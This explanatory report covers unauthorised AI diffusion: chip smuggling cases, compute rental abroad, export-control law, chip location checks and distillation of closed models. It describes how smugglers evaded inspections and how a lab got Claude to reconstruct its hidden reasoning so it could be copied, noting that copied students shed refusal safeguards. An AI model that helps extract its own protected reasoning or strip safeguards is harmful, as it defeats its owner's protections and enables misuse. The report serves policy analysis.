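# Unauthorised diffusion of AI technology, and how security, defence and civilian authorities can respond

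## What is unauthorised diffusion, and what exactly spreads?

Unauthorised diffusion of artificial intelligence (AI) is the spread of AI technology to users whom its owner, a government or an international rule has barred from having it. Most AI technology spreads from its makers to other users in ordinary ways, as when companies sell subscriptions, chipmakers fill orders and researchers publish their work. AI systems perform tasks that otherwise take human thought, such as writing, programming or recognising images. A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, make the most capable general-purpose systems, known as frontier models.

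That definition covers acts with little in common, so it matters in each case whose permission is missing. A trader who ships banned processors to China under false customs papers commits a crime, whereas a company that opens thousands of accounts to collect a chatbot's answers breaks a contract but perhaps no law.

### Whose permission is missing

An owner withholds permission mainly by contract. Companies that sell access to a model commonly forbid customers, in their terms of service, to train competing systems on its answers. Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, also closes its service to certain regions. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in breach of both restrictions. Trade-secret law also protects confidential material, such as the files of an unreleased model,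 if the owner has made reasonable efforts to keep it secret.

A government withholds permission through export controls, which require a seller to get a licence before sending listed goods, software or technical information to certain places, users or uses. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on goods with civilian uses. Its guidance of 31 May 2026, summarised by the trade lawyers Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to any "restricted-country company", meaning one with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China or Russia, even if the company itself operates elsewhere. The United States sets this embargo list itself. The United Nations has no arms embargo on China, so shipping chips to Shanghai without a licence breaks American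 law but no international rule.

A government can also change which transfers it authorises. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for some chip sales to China, so a sale that would almost certainly have been refused before the rule might now be allowed.

International rules bind states directly, and companies only through states. A United Nations arms embargo forbids weapons transfers to a named country or group. The 2013 Arms Trade Treaty requires its members to weigh the risk that an arms export will contribute to grave violations of human rights or of the laws of war. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, explains that states apply such duties to exporters through national licensing law. That law includes "catch-all" controls, which cover unlisted goods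 if they are destined for a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme, or for a military user in a country under UN embargo. Far fewer international rules address AI itself. SIPRI notes that after years of discussion, states have still not codified which military uses of AI call for especially strict control.

Permission from a technology's owner, a government or the UN does not imply permission from the others. A chipmaker may be willing to sell to a Chinese buyer whom the US government bars, and a buyer who gets the chips through a smuggler may pay full price or more. A chatbot's owner may refuse a customer to whom no government objects. A government may license an arms export that a UN embargo forbids, and the transfer then breaches the embargo even though the seller's paperwork is in order.

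### What can spread

Modern AI models run on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out enormous numbers of simple multiplications at the same time. A large data centre links many thousands of these chips. The computing power they supply is usually called compute.

Compute is used both to train AI models and to run them. During training, the model makes predictions about a vast body of text, images or other data, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the errors. Training a frontier model occupies many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Running a finished model to answer questions is called inference. Each answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, although a service with millions of users also needs a great many chips. A barred laboratory therefore needs chips in bulk to train its own frontier model, but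 if it obtains somebody else's model, it can run it for a modest number of users on a few servers.

Foreign users can use chips remotely, without the chips crossing a border. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, describes remote access as an arrangement in which a customer rents the computing power of chips in another company's data centre and receives no goods, software or technology.

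A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and SIPRI calls them essentially the model's "knowledge". They are stored as computer files, and anyone who has the files can run the model without its maker or train it further, for instance to remove its safeguards. The maker of a closed model keeps the weights and lets others use the model only as an online service, while the maker of an open-weight model lets anyone download the weights. According to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their leading models proprietary, whereas many of the flagship Chinese models are open-weight.

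Even a closed model gives its answers to every customer, who can use them to train another model. This is called distillation, and it does not require access to the original model's weights. Anthropic describes distillation as a common and legitimate method, because laboratories routinely distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones, but it objects when rivals distil a model without permission. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* compares the process to reverse engineering, in which an outsider studies what a machine does and infers how to reproduce it.

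Know-how spreads through both documents and people. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agrees common lists of military and sensitive civilian goods, defines controlled "technology" as the specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a product. SIPRI notes that this includes technical assistance as well as blueprints, formulae and manuals. An engineer may therefore need an export licence to explain a controlled process to a new employer abroad. But much of what AI researchers know falls outside these rules, because basic scientific research and information in the public domain are generally exempt, and the basic learning algorithms are usually open source.

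Finished military systems can also spread, such as drones that recognise targets or software that sorts surveillance images and recommends what to strike. Governments treat these as arms, and the Wassenaar munitions list has separate entries for military software and military technology.

Chips, weights and know-how are harder to classify because they are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military applications. In *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, Afina reports on five regional consultations held in 2025 with the help of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Participants could not agree on whether "dual-use" describes a system itself or how someone uses it. One of their examples was image-recognition software that watches for wildfires; similar software can identify vehicles for an artillery unit. If the classification depends on use, a licensing officer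 learns little from inspecting the software and has to find out about the customer.

### Which permission each route breaks

| Route | Whose permission is missing | Legal standing |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggling restricted chips | A government's | Illegal under export-control law |
| Renting chips in a third country | Until November 2026, usually nobody's; since then the US government's, above a threshold | Largely lawful for Chinese companies until the rule changed |
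| Distilling a closed model through false accounts | The owner's | Breach of the terms of service; lawyers dispute whether it breaks any law |
| Stealing weights or confidential files | The owner's | Illegal under computer-crime and trade-secret law |
| Taking know-how to a new employer | The owner's, if the knowledge is confidential; a government's, if it is controlled technology | Lawful for general skill, unlawful for trade secrets and for controlled technology without a licence |
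| Publishing a model's weights | Usually nobody's | Lawful in most cases |
| Supplying AI-equipped weapons to a party under UN embargo | An international rule's, and normally a government's | Breach of the embargo and, as a rule, of national arms law |

The legal status of renting computing power changed most recently. BIS used to advise that the export rules did not cover providers of computing capacity, because they shipped nothing to the user. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could therefore apparently rent time on them in Southeast Asia. In November, BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop companies from getting round the chip restrictions in this way. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A licence is now required to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre that gives companies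 from restricted countries more than a set amount of computing power. That amount equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to the calculation in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The rule's text does not cover rental from data centres inside the United States.

"Largely lawful" is a fair description of the earlier period, though BIS would dispute part of it. The agency now interprets an October 2023 rule as having already required a licence when a company from a restricted country remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. The National Law Review article mocks the idea that this prohibition had existed all along without anyone noticing. WilmerHale raises a doubt about the new rule itself, because BIS had supported a bill that would have given it power over remote access, the Remote Access Security Act, and Congress has not passed it.

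Distillation is the most disputed entry. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, finds most of the possible legal grounds against it weak. Copyright does not fit, because an AI system cannot be an author and the distiller never copies the model's code. Patents fit no better. A trade-secret claim faces the problem that anyone with an account can get the answers. The best argument for such a claim is that thousands of coordinated accounts let a distiller learn more than any ordinary customer could, but Sokhansanj still thinks it very unlikely to succeed under present law. The false accounts are a better target for legal action. Breaching a company's terms does not generally violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, but using false identities to get back in after the company has cut off access might.

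Other lawyers are more open to the trade-secret claim. Sarah Tishler, who litigates trade-secret cases, told The New York Times that it was not clear whether distillation was illegal. Some scholars think it violates the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, but courts have not explicitly decided the point, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*.

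The word "unauthorised" is itself disputed. *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* (Klaassen, 2026) contrasts two positions of the US government. In September 2026 the Justice Department told a court that AI companies may train on copyrighted writing without a licence, as fair use, but the government calls it a malicious attack when Chinese laboratories train on American models' answers. China has publicly rejected the distillation charges and threatened countermeasures. The two cases differ in law because a distiller has usually accepted terms that forbid the practice, whereas web pages are often not covered by any agreement. Even so, the American moral complaint is weaker than the language of theft suggests.

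Publishing weights is at the other end of the table because the owner consents and governments have mostly left it alone. The US government's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 did put export controls on model weights, but only those of the most advanced closed models, trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, as the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported. Openly published weights were outside the rule. BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce it, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the control on weights among the provisions that the November 2026 rule removed. Some open licences do forbid military or other uses. An army that ignores such a clause breaks the owner's terms, but the owner may struggle to enforce them in court.

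### How far AI resembles nuclear material

Nuclear controls are the usual precedent for keeping a dangerous technology in few hands, and they fit chips much better than other parts of AI. Enriched uranium takes large plants to produce, and a kilogram moved to one place is missing from another, so inspectors can count it and look for shortfalls. Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place, so no inventory shows a loss. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) examines how inspectors could police an international halt to advanced AI and draws the same distinction, noting that AI systems are trivial to copy and that chips and data centres are the only input with a notable physical footprint. Chips can be counted, and only a handful of companies can make the most advanced ones.

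Even for chips, the comparison with nuclear material has limits. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide, and he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Remote access has no nuclear counterpart either, since a bomb-maker must physically obtain uranium, while someone who rents a chip can use it remotely and download the results. Customs officers can seize a smuggled server if they find it, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

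### Why governments restrict AI, and whom restriction hurts

Unauthorised diffusion raises security concerns because of what recipients might do with the technology. Anthropic argues that models made by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop users from getting help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and that foreign laboratories can pass the unprotected copies to armies, intelligence agencies and surveillance services. Anthropic has a commercial interest in keeping imitators out, but the concern extends beyond American companies. Participants in Afina's consultations feared that non-state armed groups (organised armed groups outside any state's forces) would obtain AI-enhanced tools for hacking, espionage and disinformation. They were also uneasy about small munitions that find and follow targets on their own. Participants in the African consultation, held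 in Nairobi, asked for priority to go to keeping the technology from such groups because of the harm local communities would suffer. The consultations recorded these fears but did not measure how often such transfers happen.

The opposing concern is that controls deny the technology to people who threaten nobody. Participants in the same consultations wanted controls that would not sacrifice open-source AI, which gives the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, access it could not otherwise afford. They also pointed to uses in disaster relief and crisis management. Allies also object. The AI Diffusion Rule would have capped the computing power that companies in dozens of countries could import without special approval, and Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) lists India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates among them. The November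 2026 rule dropped those caps but required licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, on the ground that goods sent there run a high risk of diversion. Recipients with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier reports to BIS every month, so a Brazilian company needs a licence for chips that an American competitor in São Paulo can receive without one.

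## How do restricted chips and computing power reach barred users?

A company that American rules bar from buying advanced AI chips can pay somebody to smuggle them in or use chips in another country's data centre over the internet.

### A smuggling operation, stage by stage

US authorities described one smuggling operation in unusual detail when they announced an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper in December 2025. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, the Texan businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty two months earlier to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors also charged the owner of a New York technology company and the head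 of a Virginia firm whose parent is a large Beijing IT company. Much of the detail comes from the charges against these two men, which were unproven at the time.

Hsu and his company received more than $50 million in bank transfers from China to help pay for the scheme. Prosecutors allege that the New York defendant's associates got the chips through straw buyers, people or firms that buy in their own name for a hidden customer. The straw buyers said that the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. This lie got around the control because a supplier who thinks he is selling to an American company has no reason to apply for an export licence.

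The chips then went to several warehouses in the United States, where workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with ones reading "SANDKYAN", the name of a company that did not exist. The network shipped or tried to ship the chips to Hong Kong and mainland China, with export papers that described them as generic computer parts.

The Virginia defendant allegedly recruited people to inspect the relabelled chips for a Hong Kong logistics company, and agreed to tell them not to say the goods were going to China. After federal officers detained some of the equipment, he allegedly led discussions about a story that would get it released.

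Those inspectors worked for the buyers' side, but smugglers have also fooled inspectors looking for missing chips. The policy analyst Gregory Allen described the method in written testimony to a US House committee in 2025, citing reporting by The Information, a technology news site. When smugglers heard that an inspection was coming, they copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attached the copies to other machines. An inspector checking serial numbers against a list would then see no sign that any servers were missing.

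The $160 million in the Gatekeeper case includes failed attempts, so it overstates the value of what arrived. The US government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia equipment and cash. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, counts only 1,776 H100s from Hao Global as having reached China, based on the plea agreement. At about $25,000 each, the price in Epoch's other H100 cases, those chips would be worth less than $45 million.

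Smugglers more often start from a country where the chips have arrived legally. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described the usual pattern in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in a third country such as Malaysia legally imports the chips, relabels them, sends them to China and then disappears. He said shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 bound straight for a data centre.

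The largest criminal case so far follows this pattern. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop* reports that in March 2026 prosecutors charged three people associated with the Californian server maker Super Micro Computer, including its co-founder, with a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. According to Epoch AI's summary of the indictment, a front company ordered far more servers than it could store or use, and a network of brokers sent most of them on to China. The indictment explicitly states that $510 million worth of servers reached China, all in April and May 2025, so here too the evidence for the full headline figure is less firm.

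Much smaller orders travel the same way. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026 as part of multimillion-dollar contracts with companies that lacked credentials. Most of those institutions have ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry.

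Once the chips are in China, sellers can trade them fairly openly, because Chinese law does not forbid the sale of goods under American export control. In 2024, New York Times reporters found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell them, and one vendor described typical orders of 200 or 300 chips. Epoch AI estimates that the chips resell for up to twice the manufacturer's price, which leaves enough money to pay for warehouses, false papers and several layers of middlemen.

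### Renting chips abroad

Barred users can also rent computing power instead of obtaining the chips themselves. A Chinese AI developer might, for example, sign a contract with a company that runs a data centre in Malaysia. The operator buys the chips from Nvidia or a server maker, and the developer's engineers log in from China. They copy their training data and code to the rented machines, start the training run and monitor it remotely. When it ends, they download the weights, which can fit on a single disk.

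Operators in countries including Singapore could buy advanced chips for their data centres without a licence during the eighteen months the Trump administration took to replace the AI Diffusion Rule, Reuters reports. During that time, data-centre capacity for rent spread across Southeast Asia. Senator Maria Cantwell complained to the Commerce Department in November that it had left this route open, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. She cited press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres.

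Besides being legal, renting from a data-centre operator can give a laboratory a ready-made training cluster, which it would have to assemble itself if it bought chips on the grey market in lots of 200 or 300. But the operator can cut the customer off, by choice or under government pressure, a risk that buyers of smuggled chips do not face.

Some Chinese companies may also have bought chips for their foreign subsidiaries, a route between smuggling and renting. Reuters' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026) linked the May 2026 guidance on restricted-country companies to an unsigned paper then circulating in Washington. The paper warned that "the floodgates have quietly opened" for sales of top chips to such subsidiaries in places like Malaysia. The number of chips sold this way is unclear.

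The US government treats rented computing power as almost equivalent to owned chips. In the text of its November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security reasons that large-scale remote access is enough to train models that could support weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

### Megaspeed

A company that rents out chips has a legitimate reason to import tens of thousands of them, which makes any diversion hard to spot. Investigators face this difficulty with Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company that calls itself a core partner of Nvidia's cloud business in the region. It was founded in 2023 and had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. Bloomberg described it as the largest buyer of Nvidia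 chips in Southeast Asia.

The suspicion that Megaspeed diverted chips rests on a gap between two counts. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg's reporting that the company imported at least 136,000 GPUs, while Nvidia's survey of Megaspeed's sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000, leaving some 50,000 unaccounted for. This gap is weaker evidence of diversion than chips found in Shenzhen would be, since the missing equipment could be in storage, in transit or at a site the survey did not cover. Epoch AI therefore includes zero in its range for the number of chips Megaspeed might have diverted.

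The *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026), published on 16 November, gives the official chronology. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and in May 2025 asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean law enforcement officers inspected Megaspeed's premises together. The Justice Department then took over the lead in a criminal investigation. Singapore is conducting its own inquiry. Megaspeed says that it complies with US export controls and has hired an American law firm to review its compliance and inventory its chips.

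On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its Entity List, a register of companies to which nobody may send American goods or technology without a licence. The department is likely to refuse those licences, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). It also listed Megaspeed's parent company, four subsidiaries in Malaysia and Thailand, and an Alibaba-owned Singapore company that had a financial arrangement with one of the subsidiaries. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that the department cited a "significant risk" that the companies could divert chips to unauthorised users. Listing on that ground requires no proof of past diversion, so it does not settle whether the missing chips went to China.

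The BIS entry for Megaspeed may be narrower than it appears. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, pointed out that it lacks the usual footnote extending a ban to foreign-made goods that contain American technology. The ban might therefore not cover Nvidia's most advanced chips, which are made largely in Taiwan. BIS rejects this reading and maintains that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever it was made.

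Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed seventeen months earlier. Senator Pete Ricketts asked publicly why the department had taken so long. The delay was part of a wider pause in which the department had added nobody to the list since October 2025. Reuters had reported in June 2026 that the department was holding off on listing more than 100 companies flagged as security risks, including the Chinese AI laboratory DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

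### How many chips have reached China

Nobody keeps a record of smuggled chips, so any total has to be inferred from known cases. Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

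Epoch AI reached its figure by estimating both how many chips went missing outside China and how many were on sale inside it. The two estimates should roughly match, because every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain somewhere and then reach a user in China.

To estimate how many chips were smuggled, Epoch AI compiled alleged diversions from 2024 and 2025 reported in indictments and investigative journalism. These totalled about 282,000 H100-equivalents, nearly nine-tenths of them from the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases. Epoch AI lowered the figure to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Its median estimate was about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

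For the market inside China, Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells. It assumed between 38 and 150 vendors for 2024 and a wider range for 2025, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It allowed for much larger sellers during the months in 2025 when the United States also restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. It then added a share for buyers who arrange their own smuggling outside this market. This gave a median of about 700,000 and a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI ran both calculations many times with random values for every uncertain input, then combined the results, giving more weight to the calculation based on missing chips.

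The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what proportion of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumed between 10% and 80%, with a middle value of 25% based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If investigators have found 100,000 smuggled chips, the true total is 125,000 at an 80% detection rate and a million at 10%. The vendor figures have a similar problem because they multiply two uncertain numbers, the number of sellers and the sales of each, which compounds the error.

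Estimates of the smuggled share of China's computing power also vary widely. Epoch AI equates 300,000 H100-equivalents with about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, which implies a legal and domestic supply of roughly 1.2 million. On that basis, smuggled chips made up about a fifth of China's total at the low end of the estimate, about a third at the median, and more than half at the high end, which would have made smuggling China's main source of AI compute.

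Other estimates are similar, but they offer less confirmation than they seem to. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips reached China in 2024 (range 20,000 to 800,000). As part of that work, CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. These implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later extended the CNAS figure to 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's vendor model also borrows from CNAS, so the three estimates share some of the same guesses.

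Trade statistics are a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion in servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. This gap would appear if exporters misdescribed the goods to Malaysian officials while importers, who were breaking no Chinese law, declared them correctly. If the $3.2 billion difference was spent on the same mix of chips as in the Super Micro case, about 180,000 H100-equivalents would have passed through Malaysia alone. Some of these are probably the same chips as in the criminal cases, so the figures cannot be added together.

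Nvidia disputes the scale of the diversion. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any. By October 2026 the company was saying that authorities and journalists had found an insignificant amount compared with the capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the amount publicly alleged, which by Epoch AI's figures already equals almost a quarter of China's legal and domestic supply, unless the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases both turn out to be largely wrong.

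### Who does the checking

American officials now acknowledge that chips are being smuggled. David Peters, who heads export enforcement at BIS, told a congressional hearing in February 2026 that "it is going on." Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push* reports that Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove put the number of officers who carry out end-use checks abroad at 11. These officers visit sites to see whether exported goods are where the buyer said they would be, and they cover all exports under BIS's control, not only AI chips. Peters agreed that more money would pay for more agents, analysts and overseas officers.

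The bureau collected about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution in the 2025 fiscal year, against funding of about $191 million. Peters pointed to settlements of $95 million with Cadence Design Systems and $252 million with Applied Materials. Cadence makes chip-design software and Applied Materials makes chip-manufacturing machines. Neither sells AI chips, so these settlements reveal little about how well the bureau catches smugglers. The number of prosecutions is a better guide, and according to the November joint statement, there have been 17 defendants in six investigations into semiconductor smuggling under the current administration.

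Peters also wanted fines to start at four times the value of the illegal transaction, or well above that, although he was wary of discouraging companies from reporting their own mistakes. A rough calculation from Epoch AI's figures shows why the multiple matters. If the authorities caught and fined a quarter of smugglers, a fine of twice the value of the goods would cost the average smuggler half that value, so he could still profit by reselling the chips for double. A fine of four times the value would cost him the full price of the chips on average, which would wipe out the markup. The calculation leaves out prison sentences, which had a maximum of 10 or 20 years in the Gatekeeper case. It also assumes that the authorities can find someone to fine, but shell companies in third countries tend to vanish.

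### Chips that report their location

With so few inspectors, the obvious alternative is to have the chips transmit their location. The Chip Security Act, which members of both US parties introduced in May 2025, would require makers of advanced AI chips to track the chips' location and to tell the government if they suspected that any had reached prohibited users. The bill doesn't specify a method, but according to Infobae, acceptable ones include inspections of premises, sworn declarations by companies, and systems in which the processor signals its position when it connects to a network. Such signals are harder to evade than inspections or declarations.

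The best-known way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message. A trusted server at a known location sends the message to a modern GPU, which uses its built-in cryptographic key to return an answer that no other chip could produce. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip there could not answer a server in Kuala Lumpur in less than about 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can slow the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer. If a chip stays offline and gives no answer, that would be a reason to send an inspector.

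Engineers have demonstrated the method on H100s, but the industry has resisted making it compulsory. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Trade groups also argue that mandatory tracking would discourage export deals and shift market share to Chinese competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. The commercial worry is reasonable, since a foreign customer may prefer a chip that does not report to an American company. The technical objection looks weaker. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

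Nvidia has since changed its public position. On 30 November 2026 it announced that cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its free monitoring tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs so far, fewer than Megaspeed alone imported. Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has not disclosed any penalty for customers who refuse.

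China has its own security objections to tracking exported chips. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20. Its statement cited calls in the US Congress for tracking functions in exported chips, and reports that the technology to locate Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was already mature. Nvidia denied that its chips contain back doors. Chinese companies buy smuggled chips, but the objection would matter to any country that does not want a foreign supplier to be able to monitor or shut down its data centres.

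Location checks would not stop barred users from renting chips, because a chip in Malaysia that trains a model for a company in Beijing is still at its declared location. The Remote Access Security Act would cover rented chips, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* notes, but it is not among the three chip bills that congressional leaders have agreed to attach to the annual defence bill. The Chip Security Act is one of the three, and Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that the last committee chairman whose consent it needed agreed on 3 December 2026, though Congress had not yet passed the defence bill.

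Even if the act becomes law, it will let the authorities find a diverted chip but not stop it from working. Foster intends to propose a stricter measure in 2027 that would require every advanced processor to verify a licence before it could connect. This would legally require the remote control that the Chinese regulator complained of.

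## How can a model be copied through its answers?

A laboratory that cannot get enough chips can distil a rival's model and so benefit from the computing power the rival has already used. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that a Chinese laboratory can gain access to a forbidden American model far more easily than it can smuggle in and set up tens of thousands of chips.

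### Training a student on a teacher's answers

Engineers call the model that supplies the answers the "teacher" and the model they train on those answers the "student". The student has usually already had its general training, and may be an open-weight model the engineers downloaded. They collect thousands of prompts on the skill they want the student to learn, such as finding faults in computer code, send them to the teacher and save the answers. They then discard the poor answers and train the student on the rest.

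A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every possible next word a probability. During distillation, a program goes through the teacher's answer word by word, looks up the probability that the student gave to the word the teacher wrote, and computes a penalty:

penalty = −log p_student(next word | prompt and text so far)

The vertical bar means "given". With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.1 if the student assigned the teacher's word a probability of 90%, and about 4.6 if it assigned 1%. The program adds up the penalties for every word of every answer, adjusts the student's weights slightly to reduce the sum, and repeats this many times. The student then assigns a high probability to the kind of text the teacher writes, so it produces that kind of text.

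The term "knowledge distillation" originally referred to a more demanding method, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015. Suppose the text so far is "The bird on the wire was a". The teacher might give "sparrow" a probability of 50%, "crow" 30% and "pigeon" 15%, with the rest spread over thousands of other words. An engineer who can see all these probabilities trains the student to match them by minimising −p_teacher(w) × log p_student(w), summed over every possible next word w. The student then learns from a single example how likely "crow" and "pigeon" are, as well as "sparrow".

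Someone who buys answers from a closed model sees only the word "sparrow", not the probability the model gave to each possible word. They could estimate these probabilities by sending the same prompt hundreds of times, but they would pay for hundreds of answers to learn what the owner can see from one. Companies seldom show outsiders the full probabilities, so Lambert thinks "synthetic data" is a better name for what most people now call distillation.

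Some of this work is done openly. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. In a November 2024 paper, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a second OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to improve one of Alibaba's Qwen models. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work.

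### Why the reasoning is worth more than the answer

Recent models write out their working, known as a chain of thought, before giving a final answer. This working is much better training material than the answer alone. If the teacher answers "What is 17 × 24?" with "408", the training program can only make "408" more likely after that question. If the teacher also writes that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68 and that these add up to 408, each step becomes a training example, and the student can use the same steps on 18 × 24.

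American companies spend heavily on teaching models to reason. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and an automatic procedure strengthens whatever led to success. *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, an Economist article carried by Hindustan Times, reports that American firms use more than half of their computing power on such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A distiller can collect the successful reasoning without paying for the failed attempts. In the article's example, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples written by its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

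DeepSeek was distilling its own model there, which anyone may do, and it had access to the model's full reasoning. Outsiders have a harder time because the owners of closed models now mostly hide the chain of thought and show customers a summary. Anthropic found that DeepSeek got round this by asking Claude to imagine and write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, which let it use Claude as the judge in reinforcement learning.

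Copying answers has limits, however. Lambert notes that in reinforcement learning a model must learn from its own attempts, and that generating those attempts takes most of the computing power. A teacher can set the problems and mark the results, but the student's owner still has to run the student. He adds that training on a particular teacher's answers sometimes makes a student worse, for reasons researchers have to work out case by case. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, likewise says in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that the result depends partly on how many answers a copier obtains and partly on the copier's own computing power.

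A student does not automatically inherit the teacher's safeguards. Some of these are separate programs that block dangerous requests before or after the model handles them, and they stay on the owner's servers. The teacher is also trained to refuse such requests, but the student learns this only if its training examples include refusals, and whoever is copying the model has good reason to remove them. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that a student trained on many harmless answers about programming and defending computers may also pick up skills useful to an attacker, even if the teacher never helped anyone carry out an attack.

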